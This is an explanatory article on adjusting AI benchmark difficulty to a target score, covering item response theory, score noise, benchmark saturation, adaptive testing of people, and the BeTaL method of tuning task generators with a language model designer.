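# Tuning benchmark difficulty to a target score

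## What difficulty, a score and calibration mean for a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. The main result is usually an average score, the percentage of items that a model gets right. This score depends on both the model and the difficulty of the items, which the benchmark's makers can control. They can rewrite items, change the settings of a program that generates them, or discard items that models usually get right, until the average matches a target score. The models whose results guide these changes are called reference models.

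The same models can score about 90% on one benchmark and between 25% and 40% on another. In December 2025 the trade publication R&D World compared the companies' own figures for several leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, they scored 34.5%, 37.5% and 25.2%, respectively.

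The drop shows little more than that the items in Humanity's Last Exam are harder for these models. It could come from the subject matter, the answer format (random guessing among four options earns about 25%) or mistakes in the answer key. A score of 35% also doesn't mean that a model knows a third of what an expert knows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by the Anthropic researcher Miller (2024), points out that a score usually has no inherent meaning on its own and makes sense mainly next to the scores of other models.

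### Difficulty, floors and ceilings

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a group that fails it, so an item's difficulty depends on the group. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, for example, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that people succeeded in 75% of attempts, averaged by task, while the best models in their table, from May 2025, solved 3%. By February 2026, a system described by Land (2026) in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* had solved 72.9% of the same set. The same puzzles had become much easier for the best AI system.

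The May 2025 table also shows a clear floor effect, in which models become hard to tell apart because their scores crowd near zero or the guessing rate. Seven AI systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on the older ARC-AGI-1 scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The test set has 120 tasks, so two or three tasks separated the best system from the worst. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end, where every model gets nearly everything right. In both cases the benchmark has little discriminative power, meaning it does poorly at distinguishing models of different ability.

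A benchmark with high discriminative power can still measure the wrong ability. The ability it is meant to measure is its construct, and validity is how far the scores support the conclusions people draw about that construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the validity of 445 language model benchmarks. One of its examples is GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the marking rule is an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the marking rule can fail to reflect the construct. Some benchmarks demand a strict output format that is itself hard for models, and complicated instructions can lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. Another example is the reuse of questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses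 numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on these questions does not predict success with large numbers. Substituting large numbers would lower the average score, but partly because the questions would then also test arithmetic.

### The item response formula

A percentage mixes the ability of the model with the difficulty of the items. Item response theory is a statistical model, developed for human examinations, that estimates the two separately and puts them on one scale. Its common two-parameter form gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

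P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and each model's ability is a single number. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of success. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises around that level. A slightly stronger model does noticeably better on an item with a large a, while strong and weak models do about equally well when a is close to zero.

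The numbers have no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so analysts fix the scale by convention. They often put the average model at 0 and use one standard deviation as the unit.

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = −0.5 and a model with ability 1, the exponent is −1.5 × (1 + 0.5) = −2.25. Since exp(−2.25) is about 0.105, P = 1/1.105, or about 90%. If b rises to 1.25, the exponent becomes +0.375 and P falls to about 41%. The same model would therefore score about 90% on a benchmark made up of items like the first and about 41% on one made up of items like the second. The table adds a weaker model, with ability 0.5, and two more extreme difficulties.

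| Difficulty of the items (b) | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 0.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 90.5% | 81.8% | 8.7 |
| 1.25 | 40.7% | 24.5% | 16.2 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.6 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores ranges from 0.3 to 16.2 points, which is the statistical reason to adjust difficulty. Under this formula, an item is most informative about a model with a 50% chance of passing it.

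Real items are less tidy than the ones in the table. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe or truthful answer as correct. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. The estimates are also fragile, because data sets from human testing tend to have thousands of test takers, while AI evaluations typically put many more items to far fewer models. The researchers picked the 25 items that discriminated most in one half of their models and checked them on the other half. On AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. An item's estimated difficulty and discrimination may therefore change with the set of models tested.

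### How much noise a score carries

Even a well-made benchmark gives only an approximate score, because its items are a sample of all the items its makers could have written. For items marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error of a score s on n items as √(s(1 − s)/n). With 200 items and a score of 50%, that is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

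The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. If both score near 50% on 200 items, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and a gap must be roughly 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models item by item reduces the standard error, because models tend to fail the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, a gap of 7 points is enough. Related items increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives.

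On a 200-item test, the 16.2-point gap in the table would be about 3.5 standard errors wide by the simple comparison, and the gaps in the top and bottom rows would each be less than one. As scores approach 0% or 100%, standard errors shrink, but the differences between models shrink faster.

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The standard error formula also assumes that the items are drawn at random. Makers who aim for a target score by keeping only the items that certain models fail violate this assumption. The standard error then covers chance variation among items of the kind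 they kept, but not the effect of their selection.

### What "calibrated" can mean

In item response theory, calibrating items means estimating their difficulty and discrimination from a set of answers, so that all of them sit on a common scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the word this way. This kind of calibration does not aim at any particular average, so a set of very easy items can be as well calibrated as a set of hard ones.

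Makers may also call a benchmark calibrated when they have adjusted its difficulty so that named models average a target score, such as near 50% for the strongest model at the time. Such a claim needs to include the model's exact version and settings as well as its name. On ARC-AGI-1, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with less computing power and 88% with far more, while the version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

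ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, uses "calibration" to mean matching the difficulty of test sets. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation set was generally easier than the private one, so a public score was a poor guide to a private score. For the new version, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person, paid them for each task they solved, and recorded 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. They computed the share of participants who completely solved each task, then divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private evaluation sets whose mean human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. The semi-private set is hidden from the public, but outside companies may see it when ARC Prize tests their models. ARC Prize expects a system's scores on the three sets to differ by less than one percentage point, provided the system has not been overfitted to the public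 tasks.

That expectation is hard to check. Between two and ten people tried each task. Even if ten people had tried each of 120 tasks, a 75% success rate would have a standard error of more than one point, so the true difficulty of the sets may differ by more than the measured difficulty does. Land reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set for the same system. The gap is smaller than either score's standard error of about 4 points, and the two runs were not identical. The result is consistent with well-matched sets, but also with sets that differ by several points.

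Matching the sets by human results also does not determine how hard they are for AI. Models could score 3% or 73% on all three, and they have scored both on the semi-private set at different dates. The successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), drops the matching. Its public set is for demonstration and deliberately leaves out some of what the private set contains, to make it harder to tune a system to the test.

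Machine learning researchers also use "calibrated" to describe a model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. This is a property of the model, not of how anyone chose the items. A model that scores 40% can be perfectly calibrated, for example if it gives every answer with 40% confidence.

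### Why makers adjust difficulty

Benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as models improve, often within a few years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from the technical reports of large AI developers. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top scores are bunched together well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may later undo.

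Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top five models become impossible to tell apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, which gives an index of 0.22.

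Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The count of 29 depends on how the study computes standard errors. It uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that large test sets do not dominate the result, and this makes the errors much larger. With Miller's formula, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which the study labels low, although the gap between first and fifth place would still not be statistically significant. The index also does not measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, reaches 0.99 with top scores around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe that case as stagnation.

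Hiding the test questions, a common precaution against models that have seen the answers in training, made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. This evidence is also suggestive at most, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of age from that of expert work. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated too, partly because the saturation index falls as the number of items rises when scores stay the same.

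Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a fault if models really have mastered the task. The common response is still to retire the benchmark and publish a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) questions that practice in a case study of CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The study found validity errors in the benchmark and introduced a corrected version. It also found that comparing agents on efficiency, reliability and performance on unfamiliar tasks was still useful after accuracy no longer distinguished them.

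## Human examinations: which success rate measures best

Designers of human examinations worked out decades ago that a question measures a person's ability most precisely when that person has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, provided it can't be answered by guessing. Multiple-choice questions should be somewhat easier. These rates apply to individuals, so an exam can average 50% across a group and still measure most of its members badly. A much higher average may be right for exams that don't need to rank people.

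### Why information peaks at 50%

Item information is how much one item narrows the estimate of a test taker's ability. An item narrows it a lot if the chance of success rises steeply with ability, and less if the answer depends heavily on luck. In the two-parameter formula, P rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P). The luck in a right-or-wrong answer, measured as its variance, is P(1 − P). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

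information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) equals 0.25 − (P − 0.5)², so it peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and falls equally on both sides. If a person has a 98% chance of passing an item, an examiner would learn a lot from a failure, but failures are rare. The examiner learns little from a pass because it was expected.

An online textbook chapter, *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, derives the same product by counting pairs of people. If 50 people out of 100 pass an item, it separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, each with one person who passed and one who failed. An item that 90 people pass separates only 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, 36% as many.

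The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows how many items a test needs for the same precision at different success rates.

| Chance of success | Information per item (a = 1) | Items needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 1.19 |
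| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% or 2% | 0.02 | 13 |

A standard error of 0.2 on the ability scale requires total information of 25, which takes 100 items at a 50% success rate, 278 at 90% and about 1,280 at 98%. The exact target matters little near 50%, since moving from 50% to 60% requires only 4% more items.

Discrimination (a) can matter more than the success rate because it is squared in the formula. An item with a = 2 and a 90% success rate provides 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 units of information, while an item with a = 1 and a 50% success rate provides 0.25.

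### The correction for guessing

On a multiple-choice item, a person who knows nothing still has some chance of success. The three-parameter model adds this chance, c, to the formula:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

For someone who guesses at random among four options, c is 0.25. Real guessing is often not random, since people may rule out one option or fall for a tempting wrong one, and then c has to be estimated from the data.

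A right answer is now weaker evidence of ability, because it may be a lucky guess. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, gives the information of such an item as

a² × (1 − P)/P × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]²

which turns back into a²P(1 − P) when c is zero. The statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out where this expression peaks:

best ability = b + (1/a) × ln[(1 + √(1 + 8c))/2]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting this ability into the model gives a best success rate of (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4. With c = 0.25, the square root is √3, about 1.732, so the best success rate is 2.732/4, or about 68%.

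Guessing also lowers the maximum information an item can carry. The best four-option item carries about 0.155a² units, against 0.25a² for the best item without guessing, so a multiple-choice test needs about 1.6 times as many items for the same precision. At a 30% success rate, close to the 25% expected from guessing, a four-option item carries about one-fifteenth of the information it carries at 68%.

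Frederic Lord, a researcher at the American test maker Educational Testing Service, had earlier asked which item difficulties make a whole exam most reliable, meaning that people would get similar scores on an equivalent test. In *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1952), he concluded that the items should all be about equally difficult, and somewhat easier than the halfway point between the guessing rate and 100%. In an earlier version, *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests* (1951), Lord thought it likely that many existing multiple-choice tests were too hard on average and too varied in difficulty. Both papers rest on calculations for hypothetical tests, so their conclusions depend on Lord's assumptions about how items behave.

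The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for teachers, lists the ideal difficulties from Lord's paper. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* recommends lower figures. These are the halfway points, apart from rounding, although the report describes them as somewhat above halfway.

| Number of options | Guessing rate | Halfway point | Peak by Birnbaum's formula | Lord's ideal |
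|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 68% | 74% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 81% | 85% |

Lord's figures are 4 to 6 points above the peaks of Birnbaum's formula, but they measure a slightly different quantity, the share of a group that passes rather than one person's chance of passing. The choice between the two sets of figures hardly affects precision. For a person facing four options, an item with a success rate of 62.5% or 74% still provides about 97% of the maximum information.

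### Two tests with the same average

Lord's other recommendation, to keep the items equally difficult, matters more for anyone who aims at a target score. Suppose a model with ability 0 takes two tests whose items all have a = 1 and leave no room for guessing. Every item in the first test has difficulty 0, while half the items in the second have difficulty −4 and half have +4. The model passes about 98% of the easy items and 2% of the hard ones, so it averages 50% on both tests. Each item in the first test provides 0.25 units of information about the model, and each item in the second provides 0.0177, about one-fourteenth as much.

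A slightly weaker model, with ability −0.5, scores 37.8% on the first test, 12.2 points below the stronger model, and 49.1% on the second, less than one point below. With 200 items, Miller's formula gives the stronger model a standard error of 3.5 points on either test. Neither the average nor its error bar would show that the second test barely separates the two models.

The wide spread is still useful. The table adds a third test, with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to +2, and shows the average information per item for models at three ability levels.

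| Difficulty of the items | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Evenly spread from −2 to +2 | 0.190 | 0.121 | 0.029 |
| Half at −4, half at +4 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.125 |

A model of ability 0 scores 50% on all three tests. Compared with the first test, the evenly spread test provides about a quarter less information at ability 0 but measures the stronger models better. The split test measures a model of ability 4 best, because half its items are exactly at that model's level.

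Lord stated in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (1952) that, when items discriminate equally well, a test whose items all suit one ability is more precise around that ability than a test of varied difficulty. Weiss described the drawback in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011). Test makers often choose items of average difficulty to maximize reliability, which makes the test precise for average people but much less precise for people far from the average.

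Items can also be too alike. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests* describes an extreme case in which half the group passes each item and all items correlate perfectly. The same half would pass every item and get full marks, while the other half would get zero. The chapter therefore recommends a moderate spread of difficulty around an average of 50%. Ordinary exams are far from that extreme. In the chapter's example, a statistics exam that 12 students took, the average correlation between items was 0.06.

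### Choosing items for each person

A fixed exam cannot give everyone a 50% chance on every item, because people differ in ability. Computerized adaptive testing avoids the problem by giving different people different items. It needs an item bank, a large stock of questions whose difficulty and discrimination the examiners have already estimated. The computer presents an item whose difficulty is near the person's estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

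Linacre (2000), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, gives the example of a child with an ability of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The child passes items of difficulty 30 and 40 but fails one at 50. The computer drops back to 45, then tries 48 and 52, and the child passes all three. After failures at 54 and 51 and a pass at 49, the estimate is settling near 50. Testing may stop when the standard error is small enough, when the person reaches a maximum number of items, or when the estimate is clearly above or below a pass mark. The psychologist Alfred Binet used the same idea without a computer in his 1905 intelligence test, ordering the items by difficulty and moving each child up or down the list according to the answers.

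The score on such a test is the ability estimate rather than the percentage of right answers, because a strong candidate and a weak one both get about half their items right, but the strong candidate's items are harder. Researchers have applied the same method to language models, but most of the evidence on which success rate to aim for comes from human testing.

Researchers disagree about how many items adaptive tests save. Eggen and Verschoor (2004), in *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, cite earlier work in which adaptive tests needed half as many items as conventional tests for the same accuracy. Linacre suspects that a saving that large means the conventional test was much too easy or too hard. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (2021) adds that many estimates of the gain assume the item response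 model is correct, which is one of the things an examiner would need to check.

Eggen and Verschoor's simulations also show that a 50% average success rate does not by itself make a test precise. They created a bank of 300 items with varied discrimination and simulated 4,000 test takers for each of three ways of choosing items. The average success rate was 49.7% when the computer chose items at random, 49.7% when it chose the item on which the person's estimated chance of success was closest to 50%, and 49.0% when it chose the item with the most information. Matching the precision of 30 random items took 22 items with the second method but only 10 with the third, which was the only one that took discrimination into account.

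### Making adaptive tests easier

Strong students who are used to getting 90% on ordinary exams can find a 50% success rate upsetting. Linacre reports that testing agencies were therefore considering targets of 60%, 70% or even 80%, and says these would require 10% to 20% more items. Under the information formula, a 70% target requires 19% more items, which is within that range, but an 80% target requires 56% more.

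In *Altering the Level of Difficulty in Computer Adaptive Testing*, Bergstrom, Lunz and Gershon (1992) randomly assigned 225 medical technology students to adaptive tests that aimed at a success rate of 50%, 60% or 70%. The target did not affect the ability estimates, and the easier tests needed only slightly more items to reach the same precision, as the formula predicts for such modest changes. Eggen and Verschoor note that the method had been shown to work only for the one-parameter model, which gives every item the same discrimination.

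For items that differ in discrimination, Eggen and Verschoor had the computer pick the most informative item for an ability somewhat below the person's own. The shift is (1/a) × ln(p/(1 − p)), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the target success rate. For a target of 70% and a = 1, it is 0.85 units. In simulations with a bank of 3,000 items, matching the precision of 30 randomly chosen items took 11 items at a target of 50%, 12 at 60%, 13 at 70%, 17 at 80% and 29 at 90%. The test was therefore 2.6 times as long at 90% as at 50%, close to the ratio of 2.8 calculated from the item information formula.

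A smaller bank of 300 items had too few suitable easy items to reach the higher target success rates. A target of 70% produced an actual success rate of 60.9%, and a target of 90% produced 71.7%. Testing agencies also limit how often each item appears, so that it does not become widely known. When Eggen and Verschoor capped each item's use at 30% of test takers, the 90% target produced a success rate of only 60.0%.

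It is less clear that easier tests help the people who take them. In Kimura's survey, reported in *The Impacts of Computer Adaptive Testing from a Variety of Perspectives* (2017), about 90% of test takers called an adaptive test difficult, and about 60% felt discouraged or unsatisfied. In *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, almost 80% of the medical students who answered a questionnaire found the adaptive version harder than the usual one. Yet 84% said they kept going when it was difficult, and most reported neither anxiety nor a wish to give up. These surveys show that people notice the difficulty, but not that a higher success rate would improve their results.

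Lunz and Bergstrom (1994), in *An Empirical Study of Computerized Adaptive Test Administration Conditions*, randomly assigned students to different versions of an adaptive test and used a paper exam to adjust for differences in ability. The opportunity to control the test significantly affected performance, but the targeted difficulty did not. Rocklin and O'Donnell (1987), in *Self-Adapted Testing*, had already let people choose the difficulty of their next item. According to a 2001 meta-analysis that Eggen and Verschoor summarize, self-adapted tests reduce anxiety and raise average performance a little, but they need more items. Part of the gain may be a statistical artefact, because the usual ability estimates are more biased when people choose their own items.

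An average can also hide effects on particular groups. *Effects of Test Mode and Medium on Elementary School Students' Test Experience* describes a 2011 study by Ortner and Caspers in which people with high test anxiety did worse on an adaptive test than on a fixed one. For them, a 50% success rate may lower the ability estimate it is meant to make more precise. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, a proposal for the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, suggests a target of 62%. It cites a meta-analysis that links easier items to less anxiety and anger, and bases the exact figure on how PISA defines its proficiency levels. By the information formula, this target requires about 6% more items than a 50% target, a small enough increase to be worthwhile even if the emotional benefit is modest.

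### Ranking people and checking competence

The case for 50% assumes that the examiner wants to find differences between people. Norm-referenced tests, such as the SAT for university admissions, have this purpose and compare each person with the others. Criterion-referenced tests compare each person with a fixed standard, such as what a nurse must know to give medicines safely. If every candidate meets the standard, all should pass. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests* accepts success rates of up to 90% in tests of mastery, where students get feedback and can try again.

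A pass/fail exam needs to measure precisely mainly near the pass mark. In *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty* (1953), Lord describes the accepted rule that, on questions that can't be guessed, a borderline candidate should have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. Lord warns that this rule is not about the whole group, so an examiner who wants to pass 20% of applicants should not, in general, look for items that 20% of applicants get right.

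Suppose that applicants' abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a = 1. The top 20% then begin at an ability of 0.84. A borderline candidate has a 50% chance of getting an item of that difficulty right, while about 33% of all applicants get it right. Items that only 20% of applicants get right would be too hard, because the borderline candidate would have only about a 31% chance on each. In this example, using the harder items would be a small mistake, since the exam would need less than a fifth more items to make up for it.

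The same reasoning shows how a 95% average can be right. If the pass mark is at ability 0 and all the items have difficulty 0, a borderline candidate gets 50%, while a well-trained group with ability 3 averages 95%. The exam is as informative as possible about the candidates whose result is in doubt, and the high average means that few of this group are near the pass mark. The exam would rank this group poorly, because each item gives about 5.5 times as much information at ability 0 as at ability 3.

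Sometimes an examiner wants to know the percentage itself, such as how often a trainee makes a mistake on a routine task. A high success rate does not make this estimate less precise. With 100 items drawn at random from the task, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points at a score of 95%, compared with 5 points at 50%. Whether one mistake in 20 is acceptable depends on the job.

Removing easy items can also change what an exam covers. The University of Washington guide repeats a warning from a 1973 textbook that very easy and very hard items discriminate poorly but are often needed to represent the course. If every trainee nurse can read a dosage label, a question about it does not help to rank them, but an exam on safe practice may still have to include it. Removing items that correlate weakly with the total score also makes the exam narrower. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement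 Tests* notes that this kind of selection tends to reject the items that best predict an outside measure of the ability.

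## BeTaL and NOLLI: adjusting task generators until a model reaches a requested score

An adaptive exam for people draws on a bank of items whose difficulty the examiners already know. Makers of AI benchmarks often have a task generator instead, a program that turns a few settings, such as the size of a puzzle grid, into an almost unlimited supply of new items with known answers. They can test a model on a sample of items, change the settings and repeat until the score is close to their target. A language model chooses the settings in BeTaL, a method from 2025, while researchers chose them for NOLLI, a puzzle benchmark from August 2026. Both projects often got close to their target scores, but many different settings can produce the same score and may test different abilities.

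### How BeTaL works

Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, introduced BeTaL, short for Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop. The user describes the task, lists the parameters that the generator accepts, and names a target score and a reference model, which the paper calls the target model. A second language model, the designer, then searches for suitable parameter values in rounds:

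1. The designer proposes a value for every parameter. If a value is outside the allowed range, the program asks again and, if that fails, moves it into the range.
2. The generator uses these values to produce a small set of items with known answers.
3. The reference model attempts the items. The gap is the distance between its score and the target, in percentage points.
4. The program adds the values and the score to the designer's next prompt.
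5. After the last round, the program returns the values that had the smallest gap.

The researchers ran ten rounds, then used the best values to generate a larger set of new items and tested the reference model again. They tried the method on three kinds of task.

In the arithmetic task, a model gets two numbers and must find a sequence of operations that turns the first into the second. The possible operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squaring and taking a square root. Operations that need two numbers use the same number twice, so adding doubles it and multiplying squares it. The designer picks three of the six operations and sets the largest input (5 to 50), the length of the sequence (5 to 10), the number of times an operation may occur (1 to 5) and whether the inputs are whole numbers.

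The spatial task has two particles on a square board. The board and the particles can turn or move one square, and the model must work out where something ends up or which way it faces. The designer sets the width of the board (5 to 100 squares), the kinds of turns and moves, and whether a particle that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. It also sets the number of board turns, board moves, particle turns and particle moves, each from 0 to 15.

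The airline task extends τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent uses software tools to find and book flights, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The designer sets the number of actions (1 to 6), passengers (1 to 3) and bags (0 to 3), as well as options such as cabin class, direct flights and insurance.

Language models are poor at predicting difficulty without trial runs. When GPT-5 chose the spatial settings from a single prompt, the reference model's score was on average 45 points from the target, while settings picked at random missed by 25 points. With ten rounds of feedback, GPT-5 missed by about 5 points. Without feedback, a model can go wrong by misreading the task. In the paper's sample reasoning, both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 assumed that adding in the arithmetic task meant adding 1 and that multiplying meant doubling.

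### How close the scores came

The researchers requested scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and repeated all experiments three times with different random seeds. OpenAI's o4-mini was the reference model throughout, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 each served as designer.

The BeTaL paper compares the method with three main baselines. Random search tries random settings, or variations on earlier settings that came within 10 points of the target. Best-of-N with trials has the designer propose several settings and keeps the one that scores closest to the target in a short trial. Best-of-N with a predictor replaces the trial with a small statistical model that estimates the gap between the score and the target. On the airline task, this model explained only about 17% of the variation in gaps.

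The table shows the average gap on new items, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | BeTaL with GPT-5 | BeTaL with Opus 4.1 | BeTaL with Grok 4 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 11.8 ± 10.5 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 13.1 ± 11.6 |
| Spatial | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 7.4 ± 5.5 | 5.0 ± 8.1 | 8.4 ± 10.5 |
| Airline | 13.2 ± 10.3 | 7.7 ± 5.2 | 10.3 ± 12.4 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |

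Dsouza and colleagues claim a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines. Compared with random search, the improvement ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.8-fold and is at least twofold in only two of the nine comparisons. Compared with the best baseline for each task and designer, it ranges from 1.1-fold to 1.8-fold. The largest improvements come from the spatial task, where both best-of-N methods missed the requested score by about 30 points and did much worse than random search.

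The uncertainty is also large. Three baselines, three tasks and three designers make 27 comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap in 25 of them. Both exceptions are comparisons with best-of-N with a predictor on the arithmetic task. The researchers calculated the intervals with three degrees of freedom, but three repeats normally give two, and using two would make the intervals about a third wider.

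BeTaL had the smallest average gap for every task and designer, which is some evidence of a real advantage even though the intervals overlap. The nine results aren't independent, however, because all three designers are compared with the same random-search results. Measurement noise also adds to every method's gap. Even if o4-mini's true accuracy matched each target exactly, the average gap would be about 4 points on 75 new arithmetic items and 5 points on 50 new airline items, so BeTaL may be better than random search by a larger factor than the raw ratios suggest. The data support a modest improvement of uncertain size.

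The largest gaps between requested and achieved scores came at 90% for the spatial and airline tasks and at 25% for the arithmetic task. A search can reach a score only if some combination of settings produces it, just as an adaptive exam can reach a high success rate only if its bank has enough easy items. The paper attributes the trouble with hard arithmetic items to degenerate solutions. Its sample item gives 2.446 as the input and 4.424 as the result. Three operations solve it (doubling, taking the square root and doubling again), although the shortest sequence a designer can request has five.

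### Why the best trial looks too good

When GPT-5 was the designer, the winning spatial settings had an average gap of 0.4 points during the search but 5.3 points on new items. One reason is that BeTaL picks the best of ten noisy trials.

A spatial trial has 250 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. Suppose the target is 50% and all ten settings have a true accuracy of 55%, so each is 5 points off. Some trials will land closer to the target by chance, and the smallest of the ten measured gaps will average only a little over 1 point. On a large set of new items, the setting with the smallest gap will score about 5 points from the target.

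*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because that estimate is probably high partly by luck. The online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85.

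Luck probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 0.4 to 5.3. A confidence interval of ±12.8 around an average of 5.3 means that at least one of the underlying results missed its target by more than 10 points. An error that large would usually show up in a trial of 250 items.

The other tasks had smaller trials and therefore more noise. An arithmetic trial had 10 items, so its score is always a multiple of 10% and cannot come closer than 5 points to a target of 25%. The standard error near a score of 50% is 16 points.

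In one airline trial, the target failure rate was 75%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had already tried two settings. Tasks with 4 actions, 2 passengers and 2 bags had a failure rate of 70%, as did tasks with 5 actions, 2 passengers and 3 bags. Claude next proposed 4 actions, 2 passengers and 3 bags to raise the rate by 5 points. But the airline trials had 30 items, which gives a standard error of about 8 points, so either earlier setting could already have had a true failure rate of 75%.

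Testing the winner on new items, as Dsouza and colleagues did, gives an unbiased estimate of its gap but doesn't improve the choice. Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026), in *QuickScope*, use confidence intervals during the search itself to find the settings on which a model fails most often. When they sampled settings uniformly at random, some that looked very hard in a small sample were only moderately hard on retesting. QuickScope gives more trials to promising settings and ranks them by the lower end of a confidence interval for the error rate, so a few chance failures can't put a setting at the top. On two of three benchmarks, the retested error rates of all the top 100 settings fell within their original intervals. The method can't yet search for settings near a particular score, which Lundy and colleagues leave to future work.

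### One score, many settings

Even if scores were measured perfectly, many parameter combinations could meet the same target. In the spatial task, the board width, the four action counts and the wrap-around option alone allow about 12.6 million combinations, many of which could give o4-mini a score near 50%. BeTaL returns the combination it tried whose score was closest to the target, or the earliest if several tie. This rule does not take into account which abilities the tasks test.

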